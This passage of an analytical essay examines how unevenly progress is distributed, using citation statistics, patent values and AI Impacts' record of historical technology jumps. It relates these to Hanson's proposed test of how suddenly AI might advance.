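| Chemistry | 2.40 | 2.0% | 0.11 | Undecided |
| Physics and astronomy | 2.35 | 0.9% | 0.80 | Undecided |
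| Medicine | 2.07 | 1.7% | 0.00 | Lognormal |
| Computer science | 1.78 | 3.0% | 0.00 | Lognormal |

In the 14 fields where the power law was not rejected, the tail index ranged from 2.2 to 3.7, and the power law usually described fewer than 1% of papers. Brzezinski also summarises an earlier study by Albarrán and Ruiz-Castillo, which found more support for the power law and did not reject it in 17 of 22 fields.

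Computer science had the lowest tail index of the 27 fields, which would make its upper tail the heaviest. But a power law fits the field badly, so the index describes its tail only roughly.

Part of the gap between Redner's index and Brzezinski's higher ones may arise because Redner's 1981 papers had 16 years to collect citations, while Brzezinski's had five. In Redner's physics data, little-cited papers had about the same counts whether old or recent, but older highly cited papers had considerably more citations than newer ones. The tail therefore probably gets heavier as papers age, so comparing a young field with an old one is risky.

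### Whether all fields share one curve

Papers with 100 citations are about 50 times as common in developmental biology as in aerospace engineering. Radicchi, Fortunato and Castellano (*Universality of citation distributions*, 2008) argued that this difference reflects how much each field cites overall, and that the distribution is otherwise the same. They divided each paper's citations by the average for its field and year. After this rescaling, the distributions for 14 fields nearly coincided, and a single lognormal with σ² = 1.3 (σ = 1.14) described them well.

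Under that lognormal, the top 1% of papers hold about 12% of a field's citations and the top 20% hold about 62%. The separate estimates of σ² ranged from 1.0 to 1.8, mostly within the margin of error. That range would put the top 1%'s share between 9% and 16%. The only computer science category was cybernetics, with 704 papers and a σ² of 1.3.

Waltman, van Eck and van Raan (2011), in *Universality of citation distributions revisited*, tested whether citation counts, divided by the field's average, follow the same distribution in 184 fields. With all fields pooled, the top 10% of papers had more than 2.36 times their field's average number of citations. If every field had the same distribution, about 10% of the papers in each would exceed that threshold, and chance alone would put about 13 fields outside the range from 9% to 11%, but 55 fell outside it. The share ranged from 7% in crystallography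 to 14% in research on paper and wood. Fields that were unusual in 1999 had mostly been unusual in 1994 as well, so the differences were not just noise.

Much of the disagreement comes from papers with no citations, which Radicchi and colleagues left out. When Waltman and colleagues left them out too, only 23 of 176 fields fell outside the range, compared with an expected 14. The fields also looked less alike with three years of citations than with ten.

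Agreement on this measure would be weak evidence about lumpiness anyway, because two fields could score almost the same on it and differ greatly in how much their best papers matter. If citations follow a lognormal distribution, the share of papers with more than 2.36 times the average number of citations is 8.7% at σ = 1 and 7.6% at σ = 2. But the top 1% of papers hold about four times as large a share of citations at σ = 2 as at σ = 1.

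The common curve can also fail for the most-cited papers. The most-cited computer science paper in Brzezinski's data had 2,737 citations, about 425 times the average of his sample. Under the lognormal of Radicchi and colleagues, the chance of a field of that size containing such a paper is less than one in a thousand. Some of the discrepancy probably arises because computer science combines subfields that cite at very different rates.

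### How citations attract citations

In 1976 Price proposed a mechanism, cumulative advantage, that can generate a power law. Papers that already have many citations are more likely to gain new ones, for instance because researchers find papers through the reference lists of other papers. *How a "Hit" is Born* describes a similar effect for people, the "Matthew effect", in which famous scientists get more credit than they deserve relative to less well-known colleagues.

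Papers that report equally large advances can end up with very different citation counts if papers attract citations in proportion to those they already have. For example, suppose two such papers have one citation each, and every later citation goes to one of the two with a probability proportional to its existing citations. In the long run, either paper's share of the citations is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, so there is an even chance that one paper ends up with more than three times as many citations as the other.

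If all the papers from one year start with one citation and differ only through cumulative advantage, their citation counts come close to a thin-tailed exponential distribution. (Price's power law arises from mixing papers of different ages, because the oldest have had the longest to accumulate citations.) Among 7,399 such papers, the most-cited would typically have about nine times the average. In Radicchi and colleagues' data on 7,399 astronomy papers from 1999, the most-cited had 43 times the average, so those papers must have differed in some way besides the luck of cumulative advantage.

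A 2018 review in *Science*, which Hanson quotes, describes a model that allows for such differences. A paper's chance of gaining a new citation grows with the citations it already has and can fall as it ages, and each paper has its own "fitness", meaning its appeal to other scientists. According to the review, only a tiny fraction of papers deviate from the pattern.

If a paper gains citations at a rate proportional to its fitness (its appeal) times its existing count, the logarithm of its final count rises linearly with fitness. Normally distributed fitness then produces lognormal citation counts. At σ = 1.14, one standard deviation of extra fitness roughly triples a paper's citations. Thin-tailed differences in fitness can therefore produce heavy-tailed citation counts, so a heavy tail in citations does not prove that the advances themselves have one.

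Radicchi and colleagues mention other distortions. Self-citations raise a paper's count, papers with more authors tend to get more citations, and implicit citations, where scientists use a result without citing its source, lower the count. Implicit citation probably affects large advances most, because people stop citing a method once everybody knows it. Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, tracked the share of citations going to the papers that introduced AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, and the transformer, the design behind current language models. Both shares peaked and then fell, although language models still use the transformer.

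### Hanson's test

In March 2018 Hanson proposed using citations to settle part of a dispute with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on AI risk, over how suddenly AI might advance. He assumed that bigger advances gain more citations. He relied on the *Science* review for the claim that the lumpiness of citations, or how unevenly they are spread across papers, is remarkably constant across fields. If research in machine learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from data, were much lumpier than other research, its citations should be more unequal than those in other fields.

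Hanson expected that recent machine learning would not be much lumpier than most fields through history. He said the test could change his mind, and thought there should be enough data even if only the previous five years had been unusual. He reported no measurements himself. He later added that the value of patents and their citations might be more direct evidence.

The test takes little work, and its author specified in advance a result that would count against their view. Its weak point is the assumption that if advances are unequal in size, their citation counts will be unequal too.

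Hanson himself raised the objection that citations might depend on an advance's rank within its field and not on its size. The best paper of the year would then get the same share of citations whether it was slightly better than the second-best or a hundred times better. Because every field has a first, a second and a third, all fields would show the same citation curve, however lumpy their progress. Hanson thought this unlikely and wanted clear evidence that lumpiness varies between fields before taking the objection seriously.

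A weaker and more plausible version of the objection is that citations rise with the size of an advance, but less than proportionally. Researchers who need a method tend to use and cite the best one available, even if its lead is small. If citations rose with the square root of size, for instance, a field whose advances had σ = 2 would have citations with σ = 1. The top 1% of advances would make up 37% of the progress but receive only 9% of the citations.

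The differences Waltman and colleagues found between fields are some evidence against the strict version, since citations that depended only on rank should have the same distribution in every field. The researchers suggest that the differences may be real, with some fields relying on a few highly influential papers and others having a more balanced spread. But the unusual fields were often ones that cite little, such as engineering and the social sciences, so citation habits could also explain much of the pattern.

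Citing habits could also explain the common curve. Scientists in most fields write reference lists of limited length, read what their colleagues cite and gradually forget old papers. If these habits largely determine the shape of the distribution, fields with lumpy progress and fields with smooth progress would have similar curves. An ordinary citation distribution in machine learning would then be weak evidence that its progress is ordinary. To find out how weak, someone would need to check whether citations reflect lumpiness in fields where it is known from another source.

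Citations also miss advances that companies keep secret, and if those are the largest ones, citation counts will understate lumpiness. This objection was less damaging to Hanson's original test, because Yudkowsky's evidence for lumpy progress was AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program that learned without human games and whose makers had published their results. Citation data are a reasonable test of claims based on published work, but they could not rule out a large unpublished advance inside one company.

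*Lumpiness*, an entry on Issa Rice's wiki, questions whether the comparison with other fields is the right one. Power laws are already lumpy, so the argument for a sudden leap in AI might need only ordinary lumpiness. In that case, showing that machine learning is typical would not refute the argument.

How lumpy research progress ordinarily is depends on how narrowly one defines the field. The most-cited paper of 1981 received 0.13% of the citations in Redner's data, and the top computer science paper in Brzezinski's sample received about 0.4%. By this measure, no single paper accounts for much of a broad field's progress, which favours Hanson's view. But the most-cited of the 1,560 papers published in the physics journal *Physical Review D* in 1994 received about 11% of the citations to those papers. If the race to build advanced AI depends on a few narrow problems, the figure for a narrow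 field may be more relevant.

The same wiki entry adds that progress could be sudden even if no insight is large, because many small improvements might have little effect until the last one completes a working system. A commenter on Hanson's post gave the example of the first nuclear bomb, which needed many improvements, none of which would have produced an explosion alone. Citations can't be used to identify such thresholds, because they measure each paper's contribution separately.

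### Citation inequality in machine learning

A limited search found no published direct run of Hanson's test. Several researchers have measured parts of what the test would need, mostly with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all papers have equal citations and approaches 1 when a single paper has nearly all of them. For a lognormal distribution, the coefficient depends only on σ, and it is 0.58 for the common curve of Radicchi and colleagues.

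Ma, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Has ACL Lost Its Crown?*, studied 60,406 papers from seven leading AI conferences between 2014 and 2024. The Gini coefficients for citations were between 0.6 and 0.8 throughout. NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, was often among the most unequal. At most conferences, inequality was lowest around 2019 to 2021 and then increased. If citations were lognormally distributed, the top 1% of papers would receive about 13% of all citations at a coefficient of 0.6 and about 30% at 0.8.

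Lu and colleagues studied 7.2 million papers from across computer science. For each calendar year, they calculated a Gini coefficient for how unequally new citations were spread among the papers that received any. The coefficient stayed near 0.60 until 2017, the year the transformer was introduced, then rose to a peak of 0.69 before falling slightly. If citations followed a lognormal distribution, that rise would increase the top 1% of papers' share of new citations from about 13% to 19%.

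This is the best sign so far of a change, but the flat period before it is short because the citation data are incomplete before 2012. AI's share of computer science papers also grew from 40% to over 55% between 2017 and 2025, so the changing mix of subfields may explain part of the rise. Neither study compared its citation figures with those of other sciences.

Baseline Gini coefficients from outside AI vary just as much. *Universality of citation distributions for academic institutions and journals* (2014) gives coefficients of about 0.66 for the papers of single institutions and 0.58 for those of single journals. In *Gini coefficient of scientists and universities*, Frahm and Shepelyansky (2026) found an average of 0.81 for the papers of world-leading scientists, including Richard Feynman, with the top 1% of a scientist's papers receiving 30% of the citations.

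| Papers | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|
| Common lognormal curve, papers with citations only | 0.58 |
| Single journals | 0.58 |
| Single institutions | 0.66 |
| Individual leading scientists | 0.81 |
| Computer science, before 2017 | 0.60 |
| Computer science, at its peak | 0.69 |
| Seven AI conferences | 0.6 to 0.8 |

These figures are not directly comparable, because differences in method can change the coefficient as much as any real difference between fields. For example, if 47% of papers have no citations, as in Redner's data, and the rest follow the common curve, including the uncited papers raises the coefficient from 0.58 to 0.78. The interval between those two values covers almost the whole range of the AI conferences.

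The ratio of mean to median citations gives another rough comparison. In Ma and colleagues' data on ICLR, a machine learning conference, papers had a mean of 230 citations and a median of 35, a ratio of 6.6. Lehmann and colleagues found a mean of 14.6 and a median of 2.3 in high-energy physics, a ratio of 6.3. Both datasets combine papers of different ages, which inflates the ratio, and ICLR selects its papers, unlike the physics database. With those reservations, citations in machine learning look about as unequal as they did in high-energy physics two decades earlier, much as Hanson expected.

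Two narrower comparisons suggest the same but add little evidence. *LAND* (2026) measured citations to datasets for neuromorphic computing, which imitates the brain in hardware, and found a Gini coefficient in 2025 similar to the one for citations worldwide. *A Comparison of On-Line Computer Science Citation Databases* found steeper slopes in computer science than Lehmann and colleagues had found in physics. It interprets these as greater inequality, but steeper slopes mean a lighter tail. The steeper slopes also conflict with the low tail index Brzezinski found for computer science, and they come from fitting lines to binned histograms, which is unreliable.

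A fair version of the test would count citations to machine learning papers from a single year, over the same number of years as for other fields. It would handle uncited papers the same way in every field and compare the share of citations going to the top 1% of papers, which is very sensitive to σ. Because fields differ, machine learning would count as unusually lumpy only if it fell outside the normal spread between fields, not just above the average.

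## The money value of inventions

Money measures the size of an advance more directly than citations do, and Hanson suggested patent values as evidence on lumpiness. Economists have estimated values for millions of patents. In most of their data sets, the top tenth of inventions accounts for more than half of the total value. Economists disagree about whether the values of the top inventions follow a lognormal or a power-law distribution. Patents may also be a poor sample of innovation as a whole.

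### Ways of pricing an invention

Few patents sell at a public price, so economists estimate their value. The most direct method is to ask the owner. Scherer and Harhoff (2000), in *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes*, used a survey in which holders of German patents dating from 1977 gave the smallest sum they would have accepted for each patent if they had known how profitable it would be. The answers are guesses made in hindsight. The survey also covered only patents that the owners had kept in force until 1995, which cost 16,075 German marks in fees, so the least valuable patents are missing.

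Licence income is money actually paid, but it exists only for inventions that the owner licenses to others. A few years of royalties may also miss the years when an invention earns the most.

A third method uses renewal fees, which usually rise as a patent ages. Owners presumably pay only if they expect the patent to earn more than the fee. The method covers nearly every patent but gives little information about the most valuable ones. An owner will pay the last fee whether the patent is worth a million or a billion, so the estimated upper tail depends on the curve the economist assumes.

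Leonid Kogan and colleagues (2017) instead used stock prices to estimate the value of patents. They compared a company's share price with the market over the three days from the grant of a patent, then multiplied the return they attributed to the patent by the company's market value, according to *Apportioning Value In Patent Portfolio License And Sale Agreements* (Vigil and Zhang, 2022), a review for patent litigation. The result reflects what investors expected at the time, which may differ greatly from what the patent went on to earn. The method works only for companies with listed shares. If a company receives several patents on one day, each gets an equal share of the value (*Citations or dollars?*, 2021), which hides any differences among them and probably makes patents look more equal than they are.

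Citations from later patents are the easiest proxy for an invention's value to obtain. In *Citation Frequency and the Value of Patented Innovation*, Harhoff, Narin and colleagues (1999) compared survey estimates of the value of 964 inventions with their later citations and found that more valuable inventions were cited more. The relationship is noisy, partly because patent examiners and lawyers add many of the citations.

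### How much the top tenth holds

Scherer, Harhoff and Kukies (2000), in *Uncertainty and the size distribution of rewards from innovation*, brought together the survey, university licences, venture-capital investments and estimated profits on new drugs. They read tail indices off straight-line fits to the most valuable cases, usually about the top quarter, though only the top tenth for the German patents and about half for the six universities:

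| Data | Cases | Value held by top 10% | Tail index |
|---|---|---|---|
| German patents | 772 | 88% | 0.87 |
| US inventions patented in Germany | 222 | 81–85% | 0.43 |
| Harvard licences | 118 | 84% | 0.71 |
| Licences of six universities, by year | 350–466 | 91.5–93% | 0.61–0.65 |
| Start-ups, first sample | 383 | 62% | 0.97 |
| Start-ups, second sample | 670 | 59% | 0.90 |
| Companies after listing on the stock market | 110 | 62% | 0.82 |
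| New drugs, 1970s | 98 | 55% | 1.22 |
| New drugs, 1980s | 66 | 48% | 1.36 |

Only the drugs have an index above 1, the level below which a Pareto distribution has an infinite mean. Simulations by Clauset and colleagues showed that straight-line fits are unreliable, but the measured shares don't depend on those fits.

Patents vary more in value than drugs or companies do, probably in part because one drug or company often relies on several patents, and adding up their values evens out the differences. The drug figures may also understate the variation, because they are based on the same profit margin for every drug, and the best-selling drugs may well have had higher margins.

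Estimates from renewal data are lower. Vigil and Zhang report estimates by Ariel Pakes (1986) that the top tenth of patents held 69% of the value in France, 56% in the United Kingdom and 47% in Germany. The German figure is far below the 88% from the survey, even though Pakes included patents that lapsed early, which should have made the distribution more unequal. A likely reason is that researchers cannot tell from renewal fees how valuable the best patents are.

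### The dispute over the tail

*The Size Distribution of Profits from Innovation* (Scherer, 1998), an early report on these data, found a mixture of distributions, some close to lognormal and some closer to a power law. *Exploring the Tail of Patented Invention Value Distributions* (Harhoff, Scherer and Vopel, 1997) found that the lognormal fitted the German survey better than the Pareto or the Singh-Maddala, a more flexible curve whose upper tail is a power law.

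*Patent Citations, the Value of Innovations and Technological Trajectories* (Sanditov, 2005) reports that the tail of patent values in the survey was taken to begin at DM 23,000, which is not much more than the renewal fees. One patent in the survey was worth about DM 1 billion, so the tail covered values that differed by a factor of more than 40,000. A pure power law seldom holds over so wide a range.

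Silverberg and Verspagen (2007), in *The size distribution of innovations revisited*, studied the upper tail using citations to European and US patents, citations to patents on CT scanners, Harvard's licence income, and surveys of patent values from the Netherlands and the UK. They agreed that the distributions as a whole resemble a lognormal, but argued that the tails are heavier. According to Sanditov, they found that a Pareto distribution fits the tail better than a lognormal when the cutoff for the tail is set correctly.

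Silverberg and Verspagen used the Hill estimator for most of the data. *Where does the tail begin* gives a form of this estimator in which the cutoff is the largest value left out of the tail, so choosing a cutoff means choosing how many values to include. Silverberg and Verspagen used a statistical rule to choose that number from the data. The Dutch and British surveys recorded only ranges of value, so for those they used a maximum-likelihood method for grouped data and tried several definitions of the tail.

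They estimated tail indices of about 0.6 to 1 for the money value of inventions and 3 to 5 for citations. They warned that with an index as low as the first range, even the mean value of an invention might not exist. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) cites their work as an example of tail indices below 1.

An index below 1 is weaker evidence for an infinite mean than it looks, because a lognormal can produce one too. A lognormal with σ = 2.46 puts 88% of the value in the top tenth, as in the German survey. A large sample from it would give these Hill estimates:

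| Values included | Estimated tail index |
|---|---|
| Top 25% | 0.68 |
| Top 10% | 0.86 |
| Top 1% | 1.20 |
| Top 0.1% | 1.47 |

Scherer and colleagues measured a Pareto tail exponent of 0.87 on the top 81 of the 772 German patents. A Pareto distribution with that exponent has an infinite mean, but this lognormal has a finite mean and implies almost exactly the same exponent for its top tenth.

The table also shows why the choice of cutoff matters. Under a power law the estimate would stay the same at every cutoff, but under a lognormal it would keep rising as the cutoff rises. Telling the two apart takes many values far out in the tail, but the top 1% of the German patents contains only eight, and the Harvard dataset is smaller still. An estimate of 1.20 from eight values has a standard error of about 0.4, so it can't be reliably distinguished from 0.86.

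The curvature that favours the lognormal is not decisive either. Scherer and colleagues drew 200 random values from a Pareto distribution with an index of 0.5, then let each value raise or lower its neighbours, much as one patent can make another more or less useful. The resulting distribution curved downward on logarithmic axes, although the original values followed a power law.

The two curves differ most for inventions more valuable than any in the data. Among the top 1% of inventions, about one in 55 would be worth more than a hundred times as much as the least valuable invention in that group under a power law with an index of 0.87, compared with about one in 740 under the lognormal with σ = 2.46.

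In *Economic returns of research*, Sornette and Zajdenweber also argue for a power law, with an exponent near 1.5. They conclude that a few unpredictable discoveries may produce a substantial fraction of the wealth that research creates. But their data are the box-office takings of the most successful films, which they used because figures on the returns to research were scarce. Films, like research, depend on talent, money and luck, but the exponent for films is not evidence of the exponent for inventions.

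### Why citations look more equal than money

The index is 0.6–1 for money and 3–5 for citations, and this gap matters for Hanson's citation test. If a patent's citations depended only on its value, an index of 0.8 for value and 4 for citations would mean that citations rise with the fifth root of value, so a patent worth a thousand times as much as another would get only four times as many citations.

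This calculation is rough because citations depend on much besides value and the two kinds of data cover different patents. Patent citations also differ from citations in research papers. Still, the calculation supports the objection that citations understate differences between advances.

### Differences between fields

Vigil and Zhang calculated the top tenth's share in four fields of technology. For the stock-market values they used an extended data set from Kogan's team, with 2.8 million US patents granted between 1926 and 2019. The renewal figures derive from studies by Mark Schankerman (1998), on French patents, and Yi Deng (2011), on patents in ten European countries:

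| Measure | Drugs | Chemicals | Mechanical | Electronics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations, adjusted for age and field | 45% | 45% | 35% | 42% |
| Stock-market reaction | 57% | 60% | 52% | 60% |
| Renewals in France | 55% | 61% | 76% | 80–86% |
| Renewals in ten countries | 85% | – | – | 86% |

The share depends more on how economists measure value than on the field. In electronics it ranges from 42% to 86% across methods, while the stock-market figures for all four fields differ by at most eight percentage points.

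Patent value looks exceptionally unequal in electronics in the French renewal data, but the estimated shares depend partly on assuming a lognormal distribution. Schankerman found that a lognormal fitted better than the other curves he tried. Vigil and Zhang then fitted a lognormal to his estimates of the 95th and 99th percentiles and simulated a million patents. One electronics group had a σ of 2.12, which by itself implies that the top tenth of patents hold 80% of the value. These shares therefore aren't independent evidence about the shape of the tail.

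The ranking of fields also differs between countries. *Valuation of patents in emerging economies* (2022), a renewal study of Indian patents, found the most skewed values in chemicals and the least skewed in electrical technology, nearly the reverse of the French order.

There is less evidence on computing. The electronics group in the stock-market data includes semiconductors and telecommunications, and its subfields have similar distributions. But the classification puts computing in a different section, and none of these studies isolates software or machine learning.

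### Opportunity and luck

An invention can earn a lot of money without being a large technical advance. Scherer and colleagues followed high-technology companies that listed their shares between 1983 and 1986, and found that the companies' values became more unequal over time. Among the 53 companies that survived to the end of 1995, the tail index of the top quarter fell from 1.25 in 1987 to 0.72 in 1995.

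To see whether luck could explain this, they simulated 100 companies that started with the same value and grew at random, by an average of about 1% a month with a standard deviation of 18.6 percentage points. After ten years, the top ten companies held 67% of the total value, compared with 62% for the top tenth of the real companies. Outcomes can therefore be very unequal even if no company started with a better invention.

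Luck explained the profits from single inventions less well. Scherer and colleagues simulated races in which several firms tried to develop the same product, with random dates of entry, market shares and obsolescence. The top tenth of inventions earned at least half of the total profit in only two of the first 20 versions of the model, and in both the profit opportunities were unequal from the start. No version produced profits nearly as unequal as those from real patents. This suggests that real profit opportunities differ in size, but the size here is that of a market, which is only loosely related to an invention's difficulty or technical importance.

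### Whether small innovations hold most of the value

If Hanson's view that innovation consists mostly of small advances also applies to money, small innovations hold most of the value. Whether this is true depends on the cutoff for "small". If small innovations are all those outside the top 10%, they hold most of the value when value follows a Pareto distribution with a tail index above 1.43 or a lognormal with a σ below 1.28. If they are all those outside the top 1%, the tail index only has to be above 1.18, or σ below 2.33.

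By the first definition, the claim is false for nearly all the data on money value. All the tail indices for value are below 1.43, and the measured share of the top tenth is below half only for 1980s drugs and in Pakes's German renewal data.

Only some of the data fit the second definition. In a lognormal that matches the German survey, the top 1% of patents hold about 55% of the value. Their share is more than 60% in one that matches the six universities' licences and just under half in one that matches Harvard's. For start-ups and the stock-market values of electronics patents, the top 1% hold only about 20% to 25%.

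Even when value is distributed very unequally, it can be spread over many inventions or investments. The top tenth of the German patents contains 77 inventions. Adobe, the best investment among the 110 listed companies, made up about 15% of the portfolio's final value.

Hanson's claim also extends far beyond patents to every improvement that people put to use, such as a small change to a production line that nobody would think of patenting. If unpatented improvements were together worth four times as much as all patents, the top tenth of patents would hold only 17% of the value of innovation, even if they held 85% of the value of patents. The patent studies don't estimate the real ratio of unpatented to patented value, so they can't refute the broader claim.

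Other omissions count against Hanson's argument. The survey left out patents that lapsed early, and including them would raise the top tenth's share, because they would add many cases but little value. All the money measures leave out benefits that the inventor never collects, which may be greatest for the largest inventions. It is also hard to divide the credit among inventions that depend on each other. Sanditov quotes Silverberg and Verspagen's example of the bicycle, whose boom in the 1890s depended on pneumatic tyres and ball bearings.

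*New Economic Forces Behind the Value Distribution of Innovation* studies how businesses used the web and mobile phones. It compares the success in 2013 of incremental changes to an existing business with that of novel uses of the technology. The incremental changes were much more widespread across regions, industries and firms, but the largest value came from the rare successes among the novel uses. Business uses of technology are closer to Hanson's subject than patents are, and the result counts against his view, at least for these two technologies.

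## Jumps in historical technology trends

Citations and money measure the size of each advance individually. Another way to find large advances is to track one measure of performance over time, such as travel speed, and look for points far above the earlier trend. AI Impacts did this between 2015 and 2020 to learn how often technologies have improved abruptly, and so how likely AI is to do the same. It found some enormous jumps, but their sizes are poor evidence for the size distribution of advances in general.

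### How AI Impacts measured a jump

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) covers 38 trends in about 21 areas, from the height of buildings to the price of books. The researchers looked for trends that were likely to contain jumps. According to their *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, they collected about 90 suggestions from acquaintances, online questions, image searches for steep graphs and a public appeal. Discover magazine reported that the appeal offered $50 to $500 for strong examples. The researchers kept the cases for which they could find data. They warn that the sample is heavily skewed towards large jumps, so the frequency of jumps in it is at best a loose upper bound for technology in general.

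AI Impacts calls a jump a "discontinuity" and measures it in years of earlier progress:

size of jump = (improvement since the last data point ÷ past yearly rate) − years since the last data point.

Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago, had been rising by 2 a year until then, and is now 800. The gain of 200 equals 100 years of progress at the earlier rate. Subtracting the five years that passed gives a jump of 95 years. For an exponential trend, the same calculation uses logarithms. Because the formula subtracts the elapsed time, a long pause followed by a return to the old trend line does not count as a jump.

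To estimate the past rate, the researchers treated each trend as linear or exponential unless it was clearly something else, and they started a new trend when progress had clearly sped up. They also judged whether each jump was "robust", meaning a clear departure from a well-established trend. When the earlier data are sparse or erratic, a new point can be a century ahead of the best guess without being very surprising.

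### What the investigation found

The researchers found 88 jumps of more than ten years, and 39 of these exceeded 100 years. Only 20 of the 88 were robust, and 14 of those exceeded 100 years. AI Impacts still gave the same counts in March 2021.

The 14 large robust jumps came from ten events, because one event can cause jumps in several trends. Grace (2020) lists the events in *Discontinuous progress in history*: the Pyramid of Djoser in Egypt, the steamship *Great Eastern*, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the Paris Gun (a German long-range gun of the First World War), the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, nuclear weapons, the intercontinental missile and a superconductor discovered in 1987.

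On average, large robust jumps made up 14% of a trend's total progress but only 1.4% of its new data points. If those points were the largest 1.4% of improvements, progress would be about as concentrated as in a lognormal with σ = 1.1, close to the curve that Radicchi and colleagues fitted to citations. The comparison is loose because the choice of trends raises the 14%, while the other 86% includes 25 jumps of more than 100 years that were not robust.

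Most of the jumps came from one kind of measure:

| Kind of measure | Trends | Jumps over 10 years | Jumps over 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single features of products, such as ship size | 16 | 73 | 32 |
| Technical features, such as light intensity | 8 | 8 | 3 |
| Overall performance of products, such as cotton cleaned per worker | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Other | 8 | 5 | 4 |

A feature here is a useful quality that is not the main purpose of the work. The *Great Eastern*, launched in the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but it ran at a loss for years and never filled its holds. Similarly, the first transatlantic telegraph was an enormous advance for a 140-character message, but it was so slow that anything longer than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship.

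AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests that this pattern arises because people search hard for improvements in whatever they care about most and usually find plenty of small ones. The table fits that explanation, but six performance trends are a small sample. Grace adds that the researchers found no jumps in the three measures of overall value but may have missed some, because those measures were particularly hard to track.

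The results for ships also depend on the assumed curve. Two measures of the size of Royal Navy warships contain 17 of the 88 jumps if growth was linear or exponential, but none if it was hyperbolic, speeding up so much that the curve reaches infinity at a finite date. Assuming hyperbolic growth also shrinks the *Great Eastern*'s jump from about 400 years to 11 or 13. Nuño Sempere independently compared the size of the *Great Eastern* with that of passenger and sailing ships.

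### Nuclear explosives

An explosive's strength is usually given as its "relative effectiveness", the weight of TNT that would do the same job as one unit of the explosive's weight. By Grace's account, it rose from about 0.5 to 2 in roughly a thousand years, which is two doublings. The nuclear bombs of 1945 reached about 4,500, which is 11 more doublings. At 500 years per doubling, that increase would have taken more than 5,500 years. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* uses fuller data and puts the jump at about 7,000 years. Other reasonable choices of trend still give more than 3,000 years.

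Progress in explosives stayed fast after 1945. According to *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (Grace, 2015), the best explosive by 1960 was 5 million times as powerful as TNT, after another ten doublings in 15 years. Jumps in technology trends often coincided with lasting changes in the rate of progress. Grace counted 15 trends with a sharp change in rate, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump, though she describes this as a quick observation that needs checking.

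Nuclear weapons may not have brought a jump in cost-effectiveness, since the available figures don't suggest that the first ones were a cheaper way to produce an explosion. In 2014 dollars, TNT cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920, and ammonium nitrate with the same explosive energy cost about $5,600. The atomic bombs of the mid-1940s cost about $16,800 to build per ton of TNT equivalent, or $111,000 including development. Much later, a US plan for 3,000 new weapons implied a cost of only about $400 per ton. The comparison favours conventional explosives, because their prices leave out the rest of the bomb. AI Impacts also found no long series of prices from which to calculate a trend.

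A physical explanation for the size of the jump is that nuclear reactions release far more energy per kilogram than chemical ones. AI Impacts thinks this gap matters more than the chain reaction, which needs a critical mass of material to start. Money is another possible cause, since the United States spent roughly 1% of a year's GDP on the project over a few years. But AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* suggests that the government may have spent so much because physicists could already see that a huge gain was possible.

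### The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic

Passenger liners competed for the fastest Atlantic crossing, and their speeds rose in small steps for about eighty years. In 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across nonstop in a converted bomber, averaging 106 knots, about four times the speed of the fastest liner. AI Impacts calculates that this jump equaled 351 years of progress at the previous rate.

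Aircraft made no such jump that year. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 could reach about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the record-holding liner of 1909. If it could have crossed the ocean at that speed, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. But early aeroplanes flew a few hundred feet, and a non-stop crossing required a range of about 1,600 miles. Aircraft gained speed and range for 16 years without affecting the Atlantic record, and when their range was long enough, the record reflected all of their speed gains at once.

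The intercontinental missile produced a jump of about 500 years in much the same way. A ballistic missile flies unpowered for most of its course, so its range depends on its speed. Grace roughly calculates that even the shortest Atlantic crossing requires about 7,000 knots. The first rocket able to cross the ocean was therefore bound to be far faster than any aeroplane of the time, however gradually rockets improved. Grace points out that someone tracking rocket speeds could have predicted this jump.

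Both jumps needed only gradual gains that passed a threshold, not a single large advance. Four of the ten large robust events came from the three measures of speed across the Atlantic, where distance sets such a threshold. The choice of measures therefore partly determined how many jumps AI Impacts found.

### Image recognition and chess

Neither of the two AI trends in the investigation contained a jump of more than ten years. One was the error rate in the ImageNet competition, in which programs label photographs. The best programs of 2010 and 2011 mislabelled at least 25% of the images, and AlexNet mislabelled 16.4% in 2012. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* puts the jump at three years for the error rate, four for its logarithm and six for its reciprocal.

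This is weak evidence that AlexNet was an ordinary advance. The earlier trend consists of only two years of results, and the error rate was already falling by more than two percentage points a year. At that pace, a jump of more than ten years would have required almost no errors. On the logarithmic scale, it would have required an error rate below about 10%.

The chess data are much better. The Swedish Chess Computer Association plays programs against each other on standard hardware and gives them Elo ratings, in which a given difference in points always corresponds to the same odds of winning. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found that the best rating rose steadily from 1984 to 2018. The largest jump, in 2008, equaled four years of progress at the previous rate. A strong new program, Deep Rybka 3, appeared that year, but the association also switched to faster computers, which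 seem to account for about 120 points of the rise.

### A tail index for the jumps

AI Impacts did not fit a distribution to its jumps, and Grace lists the distribution of step sizes as an open question, but the published counts allow a rough calculation. Of the 88 jumps larger than ten years, 39 (44%) were larger than 100 years. Under a power law with tail index a, that share is 10^(−a), so a is about 0.35. This is lower than nearly every estimate for patents, and it implies an infinite mean.

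The same power law predicts about 17 jumps of more than 1,000 years, and the case summaries describe about 18. Three events account for half of the jumps described, which makes the agreement less impressive. The pyramids of Djoser and Meidum each count three times, for three measures of height, and Columbus's second voyage counts three times, for passengers, messages and military loads.

Much of the spread in jump sizes comes from dividing by the past rate of progress. A tenfold improvement equals about seven years of progress if the technology had been improving by 40% a year, but about 2,300 years if it had been improving by 0.1% a year. The 1919 flight raised the Atlantic speed record by about 80 knots, a jump of 351 years. In 1974 the SR-71, an American spy plane, raised it by more than 500 knots, a jump of only 21 years because progress had become so fast. On a logarithmic scale, the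 1919 improvement was about three times as large as the 1974 one, but it equals 17 times as many years of progress.

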